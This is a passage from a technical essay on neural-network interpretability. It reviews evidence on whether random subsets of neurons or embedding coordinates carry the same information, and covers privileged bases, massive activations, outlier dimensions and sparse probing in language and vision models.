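| Only A contains y | Disagreement in information: the rest lacks y | Train a probe on the rest |
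| The state at this position affects the output | Nothing about subsets | Patch the whole state |
| Patching the whole state would do what patching A does | The same causal effect from A as from the whole | Patch the whole state |
| A is sufficient for the behaviour | Nothing about agreement | Denoise A and look at the full output |
| A is necessary for the behaviour | The rest can't produce the behaviour without A | Noise A |
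| The behaviour depends on content that only A holds | A is sufficient and the rest is not | Denoise A and the rest in separate runs |

Every claim in the table that needs agreement extends a result from A to coordinates the researcher didn't examine. Claims about a single location need disagreement, so one layer can't support both kinds of claim about the same property.

### Where the charge comes from

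A version of the charge appears in *Geometric Stability*, which Raju first released on 14 January 2026. An early version argues that work on steering and on causal interventions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, "assuming that concepts are encoded as stable linear directions within the latent space". In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The paper's two examples of causal interventions, a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues that located facts inside GPT models and the work of Geiger and colleagues on DAS, both use forms of activation patching. Raju objects that such methods typically don't measure the stability they rely on, and that steering vectors may become unreliable if the geometry is brittle.

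That version separately discusses linear probing as a standard way to judge how well a model will transfer to new tasks. Its objection is that such evaluations don't account for how rigid the representation is. Neither passage claims that a probe or a patch is invalid unless random halves of the neurons agree. The early version also uses "stable" more broadly, to include robustness to changes in the data. A direction could stay the same from one dataset to the next even if two halves of the coordinates arrange the inputs quite differently.

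In the later revision, Raju narrows the implications for interpretability to probes on subsets of features, and acknowledges that the study did not test patching or steering. Raju has direct evidence for the claim about probes, from probes trained on random halves of vision models. The revision also drops an earlier, broader warning that a model with fragile geometry might fail unpredictably when its inputs changed. When Raju tested vision models on corrupted photographs, Raju found no clear relationship on CIFAR-100 and a weak correlation on CIFAR-10 in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

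The early version included steering experiments on synthetic sentences and two standard language datasets. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) reports experiments on the same three kinds of data, and the results count against a broad reading of the charge. For each sentence-embedding model, Raju trained a probe on the whole embedding, moved the embeddings along the direction of the probe's weights, and measured how far the probe's accuracy fell. If steering along a direction in the whole embedding depended on agreement between halves of the coordinates, models with more agreement should have been easier to steer. On synthetic sentences they were, and the correlation between agreement and steerability was 0.77 across 69 models. On real data, with 35 models, the correlation was 0.10 for judging sentiment and 0.35 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and neither was statistically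 significant.

A different measure, which compares distances in the whole embedding with the class labels, did much better. It correlated with steering at 0.89 to 0.97 across the three datasets. Raju attributes the difference to the synthetic sentences varying mainly in sentiment. Real sentences vary in many other ways, so a model can arrange them consistently across its coordinates but poorly for a given task.

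The experiment measured only the effect on a probe, because no later layers were involved. Moving an embedding by a distance α along the probe's weights w adds the same amount, α‖w‖, to its score for every input. For a yes-or-no property, the loss of accuracy therefore depends only on how far the inputs lie from the probe's threshold. A language model's own layers might respond differently.

### Rotating the coordinates

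One might object that agreement between subsets of the residual stream can't matter, because the coordinates are arbitrary. If one rotates the state with an orthogonal matrix Q and rotates the probe's weights to match, every prediction stays the same:

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh

Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the sum of a probe's squared weights, so training with the usual penalty on that sum finds an equivalent probe in the new coordinates. Patching the whole state is also unaffected, as is patching along a direction if the direction is rotated too. But a rotation can change whether subsets agree. If a network holds a signal s as (s, 0), only the first coordinate contains it. After a 45° rotation the state is (s/√2, s/√2), and both coordinates contain it.

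*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* uses symmetries of this general kind to work out which simple probes are natural to use, and finds that linear probes are the first level of a hierarchy of polynomial probes. Rotation keeps a linear probe linear and a quadratic probe quadratic, but it generally turns a probe on fifty neurons into one that uses every neuron.

In the revised *Geometric Stability*, Raju uses that difference to answer the objection, arguing that it no longer applies once an analysis selects coordinates. The reply seems right. Suppose a researcher copies the first coordinate from a source with s = 1 into a base with s = −1. In the original coordinates, the result is (1, 0), which is the source state. In the rotated coordinates, the result is (1/√2, −1/√2), which corresponds to (0, −1) in the original ones. The signal has moved only halfway to its source value, and the second coordinate,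 which was 0 on every input, is now −1. The result of keeping only the fifty neurons with the largest probe weights, or the first few hundred entries of an embedding, also depends on the axes.

The objection doesn't apply to MLP neurons, whose axes matter to the computation. In the residual stream, if the axes bore no relation to the content, two random halves of a wide state would tend to agree in geometry. Each half would amount to a random projection, and projections onto enough random dimensions roughly preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). When Raju simulated states whose main directions of variation had random orientations, the halves' RDMs had a rank correlation of 0.98. So if the halves of a trained network's state disagree strongly, that is evidence against the objection's premise that the axes are arbitrary.

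## Evidence that random subsets carry the same information

Agreement in information is the easiest of the four kinds to test, because a researcher only has to train probes on random subsets. Between 2021 and 2023, two groups tested random subsets of neurons in image classifiers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover text encoders and language models.

### Diffused redundancy

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied 30 networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They used the penultimate layer, whose neurons feed directly into the output. For each subset size, they drew five random subsets of these neurons and trained a new linear probe on each to classify photographs from other collections: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds) and Flowers (102 kinds).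 In a ResNet50, a common convolutional network with 2,048 neurons in this layer, a probe on a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Their measure of diffused redundancy is

DR = 1 − f/d

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest subset size at which random subsets reach, on average, a share δ of the full layer's accuracy. A DR of 0.9 means that a random tenth of the layer is enough. The table converts their results for δ = 0.9 into the share of neurons that a probe needs. The values are coarse, because the researchers tested only a few subset sizes.

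| Model | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| ViT-S/32 | 384 | 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The 90% threshold is lenient. If the full-layer probe is right on 95% of photographs, a subset passes with 85.5%, which is nearly three times as many mistakes. The percentage of neurons needed also depends on the layer's width. On CIFAR-10, all six models need between 100 and 205 neurons, which is a small share of VGG16's layer but almost a third of a ViT's. When Vedant Nanda and colleagues tested versions of ResNet50 with narrower penultimate layers, the redundancy shrank, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed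 about 90% of them.

The number of neurons needed depended on the task as well as the network, and the collections with about 100 classes generally required more than the other two. Models pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet were more redundant, and so were models with adversarial training, in which the training images contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, a random 10% of the neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the full layer. Two random subsets of that size had a CKA of about 0.8 with each other, while the ordinary ResNet50 needed subsets of 20% to reach that level.

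The CKA curves were almost the same for all four collections, although probe accuracy differed greatly between them. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most, but a task may depend on smaller differences. So a CKA of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on a subset will be accurate, or that the subset ranks similar inputs by distance in the same order as the full layer.

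Varying the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.8 had almost no effect on redundancy, even though dropout switches off random neurons during training and so might be expected to make the network depend less on any particular one. Penalizing correlated neurons also had almost no effect. Vedant Nanda and colleagues conclude that diffused redundancy may be unavoidable once a layer is wide enough.

As the researchers removed neurons, accuracy fell much further in a few classes than in the others, which can't be seen from average accuracy alone. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every class has the same accuracy. It rose as accuracy fell in every model and every collection. A probe that keeps 90% of the full accuracy on ten equally common classes may have lost a little accuracy in each class or all of it in one. In the second case, a researcher interested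 in that class would draw the wrong conclusion from the subset.

### Why a random subset can be enough

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of states varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. The first k of these principal components capture as much variance as any k directions can. Vedant Nanda and colleagues found that in their ResNet50s, probes on k random neurons did worse than probes on the first k principal components when k was below about 20% of the layer, and about as well when k was larger.

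Random subsets would carry the same information if the states varied in far fewer directions than there are neurons. Suppose every state has the form h = Uc, where c is a list of r numbers that depend on the input and U is a fixed matrix with one row per neuron. A subset A then holds h_A = U_A c, where U_A contains the rows for the neurons in A. If those rows are enough to solve for c, a linear map can recover the whole state from the subset, and a probe on the subset can match any probe on the full layer. This takes at least r neurons, and each of the r numbers has to affect enough neurons that a random subset is likely to include some of them.

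For example, let c consist of two numbers, a and b, and compare two layers of four neurons:

Mixed layer: a + b, a − b, 2a + b, a + 3b

Concentrated layer: a, 2a, 3a, b

Any two neurons in the mixed layer determine both numbers, but three of the six possible pairs in the concentrated layer contain no information about b.

Even in the mixed layer, pairs of neurons that carry the same information can give different distances between the same inputs. In the first two neurons, inputs with (a, b) = (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at distance 2 from an input with a = b = 0. In the last two, the distances are 5 and about 2.2. Fitting a probe's weights can compensate for this difference, but a table of distances has no weights to fit.

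### Sampling coordinates and random projection

Preserving distances therefore requires something more. Let z be the difference between two states, with entries z₁ to z_d, so that the squared distance is Σzᵢ². If a researcher samples k coordinates at random, adds up their squares and multiplies by d/k, the result is correct on average. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of the true squared distance, is

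√[(d·Σzᵢ⁴/(Σzᵢ²)² − 1)/k] × √[(d − k)/(d − 1)]

The second factor is there because a subset never contains the same coordinate twice. The ratio in the first factor, d·Σzᵢ⁴/(Σzᵢ²)², measures how unevenly the difference is spread across coordinates. It equals 1 when all coordinates contribute equally, which makes the error zero, and rises to d when one coordinate holds the whole difference. Sampling coordinates is like estimating a country's total income from a random group of people, which works badly if one person earns most of the income.

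A random projection avoids this problem by mixing the coordinates first. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with weights drawn from a normal distribution. However z is spread over the old coordinates, each new one is a normal variable whose variance is proportional to the squared distance. Averaging the squares of k new coordinates therefore estimates the squared distance with a relative error of √(2/k). The table compares the two methods for d = 1,000 and k = 100.

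| How the coordinates share the difference | Error when sampling | Error with random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all 1,000 | 0% | 14% |
| Like draws from a normal distribution | 13% | 14% |
| Equally among 10, with nothing in the rest | 94% | 14% |
| One coordinate holds all of it | 300% | 14% |

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends the guarantee from one distance to all the distances in a set of inputs. The chance that a projection badly distorts a given distance falls exponentially as k grows. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of inputs n, so k proportional to log n is enough to keep every distance close to its true value. The lemma holds for any data, whereas a comparable guarantee for sampled coordinates requires each difference to be spread across many coordinates.

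Vedant Nanda and colleagues found that probes on random neurons were clearly more accurate than probes on the same number of random projections. The lemma might suggest that random projections would do at least as well, but it concerns distances and not probe accuracy, so this result doesn't contradict it. Still, if the neuron axes were arbitrary, choosing k neurons would amount to a random projection, and the two should have performed alike. Unless the difference comes from how the probes were trained, it is evidence that individual neurons in this layer carry information in a form that random mixing degrades.

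### Chunks of wide networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, ran a test without new probes. They kept a random "chunk" of neurons from the last hidden layer, set the layer's other neurons to zero, and used the network's own output weights to classify the images. They repeated this 500 times for each chunk size. The full layer had 512 neurons in the networks trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits, 512 in those trained on CIFAR-10, and 1,024 in those trained on CIFAR-100.

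Chunks of at least about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100 made about as many mistakes as complete networks trained with a layer of the same size. Above those sizes, a chunk's error approached that of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks. The gap shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons in the chunk, so quadrupling the chunk halved the gap. The error in an average of repeated measurements shrinks at the same rate when each measurement has independent noise.

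Doimo and colleagues checked this interpretation by using a linear map to predict the whole layer's activity from a chunk. For chunks above the threshold size, the map explained almost all the variance, and the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons. The researchers call such chunks clones and estimate that a 512-neuron layer trained on CIFAR-10 contains about five. The layer's states vary locally in only about 12 independent directions, which fits the account that a few numbers determine the activity of many neurons.

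Clones appeared only when the network classified all its training images correctly and was trained with weight decay. Without weight decay, the errors of the linear map stayed correlated and the 1/√w pattern disappeared. ResNet50s trained on ImageNet didn't meet the first condition. Even the widest, with 8,192 neurons in the last hidden layer, misclassified about 8% of its training images. A chunk of 4,096 neurons reconstructed the rest of the layer less well than clones did in the smaller tasks.

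The redundancy that Vedant Nanda and colleagues found in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet doesn't necessarily contradict this, because their criterion was easier to meet. They trained a new probe for each subset and required only 90% of the full layer's accuracy, mostly on tasks with far fewer classes than ImageNet. A layer can meet that criterion without containing two complete copies of what it has learned.

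This experiment gives more evidence about causal effect than a probe can, because the chunks used the network's own output weights. But the last hidden layer is a favourable case, since only a linear output follows it and the answer depends only on which class scores highest. If two halves carry the same content, zeroing one of them roughly halves every score and leaves the order unchanged. If neurons were zeroed in an earlier layer, the layers after it might respond quite differently to the halved activations. As with the deleted frequencies in modular addition, we also can't infer what patching neurons would do from the effect of zeroing them.

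### Text embeddings

In text encoders, too, half the coordinates often suffice. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six encoders on 14 retrieval tasks (finding documents relevant to a query) and 12 classification tasks. For each share of coordinates removed, they made ten random draws, and the results varied little between draws. The table gives the performance of a random half of the coordinates as a percentage of the full embedding's and, for comparison, the result of halving the length with PCA.

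| Encoder | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, PCA | Classification, random half | Classification, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

Every encoder kept more than 94% of its performance, except Contriever on retrieval. The researchers also removed the last half of the coordinates and compared how the full and shortened embeddings ranked documents. The rank correlation was above 0.8 for every encoder. This is closer to a test of readout than the performance scores are, because it compares the rankings themselves.

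Takeshita and colleagues ruled out several possible causes. Embeddings didn't retain more performance after truncation when their coordinates were more correlated, or when the embeddings were bunched in a narrow cone. They propose instead that many coordinates are harmful, so a random cut removes bad ones along with good ones. When they removed each of E5-large's 1,024 coordinates in turn, the average classification score rose in 430 cases.

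But the individual effects are tiny. Nearly all of those scores lie between 0.7140 and 0.7146, so the direction of the change may be due to chance for many coordinates. The researchers also report that more than 20% of MPNet's coordinates were harmful on five of 13 retrieval datasets. But if each coordinate had an independent 40% chance of being harmful on each dataset, about 22% would be harmful on exactly five.

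The sampling argument is a simpler explanation. Retrieval compares embeddings with a similarity score that sums small contributions from all the coordinates. If the contributions are about as uneven as draws from a normal distribution, squared distances can be estimated from a random 512 of 1,024 coordinates with an error of about 4%. This works even if the coordinates aren't copies of one another, which would explain why correlation between them was a poor predictor.

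How many coordinates can be removed depends on the encoder and the task. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) kept only the first few coordinates of each embedding. Two large encoders lost very little classification accuracy with eight coordinates, but E5-large lost about 13 points with 128. Performance fell more on retrieval and sentence similarity than on classification.

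### Embeddings trained for truncation

Some encoders are trained to produce embeddings that remain useful when truncated. Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, which scores the first 8 coordinates, the first 16, the first 32 and so on as separate embeddings during training. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), recent models including Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding use this method.

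Matryoshka training seems unnecessary for moderate truncation. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) applied the same truncation to encoders trained with and without the Matryoshka method. The encoders trained without it were competitive, and often better, until truncation removed about 80% of the coordinates. Vedant Nanda and colleagues had found something similar in a Matryoshka-trained ResNet50, where the leading neurons did better than random ones when there were very few of them, but random subsets soon caught up as the number grew.

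The choice of subset matters more for fine distinctions. In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) tested three Matryoshka encoders on hierarchies of concepts, such as Wikipedia's categories. They found each concept's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many belonged to the same category. At the most detailed level of the hierarchy, the leading coordinates did better than an equal number taken at random or from the end, and the advantage was largest for short embeddings. Matryoshka training optimises the leading coordinates to work as an embedding on their own, so a small random subset of coordinates isn't interchangeable with them.

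### Half of a language model's last state

A language model uses its state again for every token it writes. Takeshita and colleagues removed either the first or the second half of the final hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the step that turns the state into scores for the next token. They did not retrain the models. The table gives the percentage scores on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

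| Model and test | Full state | First half removed | Last half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 68.1 | 58.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 71.8 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 76.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 76.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Truncation reduced performance on exam questions much less than on mathematics. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer requires one choice among a few options, whereas a solution to a mathematics problem may run to a couple of hundred tokens, and one wrong token can derail the rest. If the truncated model picked an acceptable token 98% of the time, it would get through 200 tokens without a mistake in only about 2% of attempts. A small loss of information at each step could therefore remove almost all of the model's ability to solve mathematics problems.

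A third test, the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD 2.0, probably doesn't show that the two halves carry the same information, even though both models scored 50.07 with either half removed, against 51.87 and 50.12 with the full state. A model can score 50.07 by declining to answer every question, because 5,945 of the 11,873 questions in the benchmark's development set have no answer.

### What random subsets can miss

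These results all concern properties that many neurons carry. If only m neurons in a wide layer carry a property, a random subset containing a fraction f of the layer will miss all of them with probability about (1 − f)^m. For a tenth of the layer, this probability is about 0.5% if 50 neurons carry the property and 73% if three do. A random half of the layer would still miss all three about 12.5% of the time.

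Standard benchmarks would barely show such a loss. If a property matters for one input in 1,000, losing it completely lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Random halves of the DINOv2 vision models that Raju tested differed by more than that on CIFAR-10. Interpretability researchers often look for this kind of property, such as a single fact or an unusual behaviour, and a random subset's high average score gives them little reason to expect to find it there.

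## Evidence that some coordinates matter far more than others

Random subsets of coordinates do well when many coordinates carry the same content. In trained transformers, however, a few coordinates behave very differently from the rest, and a random subset may miss them.

### Privileged bases

A basis is a set of axes for describing a vector. Researchers call it privileged if something about the network or its training makes features more likely to line up with those axes than with random directions. MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each of them separately, so its effect depends on the axes. For instance, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating the vector by 45° first gives about (2.8, 1.4), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating it back gives (3, −1).

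In theory, the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because one can rotate them without changing the outputs. If so, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its magnitude in each, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a feature of magnitude 100 would add only about 3 to a typical coordinate.

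In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model of that width, by contrast, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. Since a threshold of 6 is arbitrary, Elhage and colleagues also measured the kurtosis of each state. For entries that average zero, this is d·Σhᵢ⁴/(Σhᵢ²)², the same measure of unevenness that determines the error in estimating distances from sampled coordinates. Kurtosis is about 3 for draws from a normal distribution, which the entries should resemble if the axes are arbitrary. The model's states had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

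Elhage and colleagues first suspected that the outliers came from LayerNorm, the step that rescales the state before a layer reads it, because it depends slightly on the axes. The outliers remained when they removed that dependence. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so its outputs don't depend on the axes either. They then trained new models with a fixed random rotation wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared along the axes in which the layers computed.

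That pointed to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively identified it as the cause. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling, did not develop a privileged basis. This result comes from one very small model, but it is consistent with Adam being the cause. A transformer could seemingly compute the same things with any choice of axes for its residual stream, but the axes do seem to affect where training puts the content.

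### One coordinate can set every cosine distance

Researchers often compare two states u and v by their cosine similarity, Σuᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖). This is a sum over coordinates, so one can measure how much each coordinate contributes. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured these contributions in four language models whose states have 768 coordinates (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet), using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed over 99% of the average similarity. In older word vectors, the top coordinate contributed much less, about 3% in Word2Vec and about 10% in GloVe.

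A large, constant coordinate pushes all similarities towards 1 without changing their order much, but a large coordinate that varies can change the order completely. To separate the two cases, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and compared the new similarities with the old ones. The new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the originals after one coordinate was removed from XLNet's final layer, and 23% after three were removed from GPT-2's.

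XLNet's final layer shows what this does to a comparison between halves. One coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose the large coordinate is 180 on half of the inputs and 90 on the rest, and treat the other coordinates as independent draws with mean 0. In the half of the layer that contains the large coordinate, the other 383 add only about 383 × 0.77² ≈ 227 to a state's squared length. The large one adds 32,400 or 8,100. If it is m on one input and n on another, their cosine distance in this half is about 1 − mn/√((m² + 227)(n² + 227)):

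| Large coordinate on the two inputs | Distance in the half that contains it | Distance in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 180 and 180 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| 180 and 90 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 90 and 90 | 0.027 | 1.00 |

Chance variation in the other coordinates changes these distances by only 5–7%, so the large coordinate determines which of the three levels each pair falls into. It has no effect on distances in the half that doesn't contain it. Even if the two halves were identical apart from this coordinate, the rank correlation between their RDMs would be only about 0.2. Averaging over many random splits doesn't raise the correlation, because every split puts the large coordinate in only one half.

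Euclidean distance has a similar weakness. A constant coordinate cancels when one state is subtracted from another, but a single coordinate that changes from 180 to 90 adds 8,100 to the squared distance, while the other 383 coordinates together add about 454. Linear CKA also removes the effect of constant coordinates, but not of coordinates that vary widely.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the best remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities between standardised states matched human judgements of word similarity better than similarities between the original states did, except in the early layers of BERT.

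Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. Two halves of a layer can therefore give different cosine similarities because of a coordinate that barely affects the output.

### Massive activations

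Other large values matter a great deal. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single entry that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median of its state. In LLaMA2-7B, these entries occur in just two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, while a typical entry in the same state is about 0.2.

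Setting these massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear reduced LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37% and left it unable to predict text. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations made no difference. Setting the massive activations to their average values instead changed accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Mingjie Sun and colleagues conclude that later layers use them as constants.

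The usual methods give conflicting results for such a coordinate. A probe can decode almost nothing from it, because its value barely changes from one input to the next. Zeroing it makes it look indispensable. Patching it from another input should have little effect if both tokens have the massive activation, because the patch copies nearly the same number. A random half of LLaMA2-7B's coordinates has about a three-in-four chance of including at least one of the two, so an experiment that zeroes random halves could mainly measure the loss of these near-constant values.

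*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, where they stay nearly constant until a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Changing the normalisation suppressed massive activations without making language modelling worse. Transformers in general evidently don't need them, although you can't simply remove them from a model that has learned to use them.

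In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) traced the trigger for massive activations to a single coordinate. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, massive activations come from the MLP in the second layer, whose input has 2,048 coordinates. On a token that developed massive activations, coordinate 894 of this input was 8.8, and every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. When the researchers gave the MLP random vectors, its output contained massive activations if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in coordinate 0 or 1742. They found such a coordinate in all six models they examined, which had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

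Random vectors are unlike the MLP's normal input, but the test suggests that two halves of this vector differ sharply in causal effect, since only one contains the trigger. Mao and colleagues also dispute part of the earlier mathematical explanation by Shangwen Sun and colleagues, which assumed that the activation function leaves its input almost unchanged on these tokens. That was approximately true in only one of the six models. The evidence that early MLPs create the values doesn't depend on this assumption.

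### Outliers in the last layer

Massive activations appear on a few tokens in the middle of a network, whereas some coordinates in the last layer are large on most inputs. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value fell among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. They tested eight models on 50,000 passages. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that each model predicted correctly in full, with the outliers set to zero, and with all other coordinates set to zero.

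| Model | Outliers | Full model | Without outliers | Outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

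These layers have between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates, so the outliers are at most about 1% of each layer's coordinates. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

In most of the models, the outliers raise the scores of very common tokens such as "the". Pythia's 36 outliers add about as much to the scores of the tokens they favour as its other 5,084 coordinates do. When a rarer word is right, the other coordinates can outweigh the outliers. But in OPT, the outliers' contributions add up to almost nothing, so removing them has little effect. Macocco and colleagues studied different models from Timkey and van Schijndel and defined outliers differently, but both studies found that some very large coordinates hardly mattered, so size alone doesn't show whether a coordinate is important to the output.

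### Sparse probing

A neuron can also be special because of the property it carries, however large or small its activations are. To find such neurons, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes that could give non-zero weights to at most k neurons (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023). Choosing which k neurons to use is difficult because a layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 2 × 10¹⁵ different sets of five, too many to try them all.

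Their main method started with the neurons whose average activity differed most between examples with and without the property. They trained a probe on these neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated both steps until k neurons remained. For small k, they also used an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best set among the neurons that pass the first filter. In both cases, they trained a final probe on the chosen neurons and tested it on new examples.

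Gurnee and colleagues applied this to the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for over 100 properties, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that a probe often needed only one neuron to identify the general context of a passage. Some neurons were active almost only in French text, in patent documents, or in code written in the Go programming language. The word "return" is a keyword in many programming languages, but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, even though a probe could still identify French from one neuron in the largest model. That model has about 524,000 MLP neurons, compared with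 about 12,000 in the smallest, and presumably has other ways to tell that a text is French.

Identifying a compound word such as "social security" usually took several neurons. Individual neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, although many had seemed to identify one compound word almost perfectly before the researchers ran much more text through the models. The neurons that respond to "social security" mostly don't share their other triggers, so adding up the activations of three of them separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. This is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a different combination of neurons.

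A probe can need several neurons even without superposition. For example, a probe for "living female soccer player" might combine three neurons that each represent a simpler property. The number of neurons can also vary widely within one category. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that information about verbs was spread over many neurons, while information about interjections was concentrated in fewer.

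In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for coordinates that distinguish human from AI writing. They used BERT without further training and took the state at a special first token in each of its 12 layers, giving 12 × 768 = 9,216 coordinates, which they call neurons. For each of six text generators, they trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, using 7,500 texts split into training and test data in 15 different ways. For each generator, between 45 and 62 neurons received a non-zero weight in at least 12 of the 15 runs. Probes on these neurons alone classified 86.5–97.2% of texts correctly, depending on the generator, compared with 90.5–98.8% for probes on all 9,216.

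### What a neuron ranking measures

Studies that select neurons often rank them with a probe and then judge the ranking by how well the same kind of probe does on the top few. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. A strong probe may do well even when the neurons are badly chosen, and a good ranking may look bad because the probe is weak.

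To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second added neurons one at a time according to how much each improved a probe that assumes normally distributed activity (the Gaussian probe). The third used no probe and ranked neurons by the difference between their average values for different labels. They then tested both kinds of probe on each ranking, its reverse, and a random order, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

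In about half of the combinations, the top neurons beat random ones, and random ones beat the bottom ones. In most of the others, one kind of probe, sometimes the Gaussian and sometimes the linear, did better on random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the other kind did on its own top-ranked neurons. The Gaussian probe also did relatively well at learning random labels, so some of its accuracy probably came from memorising words. With only a few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate on neurons selected using the Gaussian probe than on those selected using the linear probe itself.

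Antverg and Belinkov also changed the values of the selected neurons and measured how this affected the model's predictions about the property. The ranking that didn't use a probe was not the best for decoding, but it found more of the neurons that the model uses. The neurons that encode a property overlapped with the neurons that the model uses to express it, but the two sets were not identical.

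A large weight may also belong to a neuron that only cancels noise, as in the earlier two-neuron example. A general formula shows why. If the states in two classes vary in the same way around their averages, the best weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹δ

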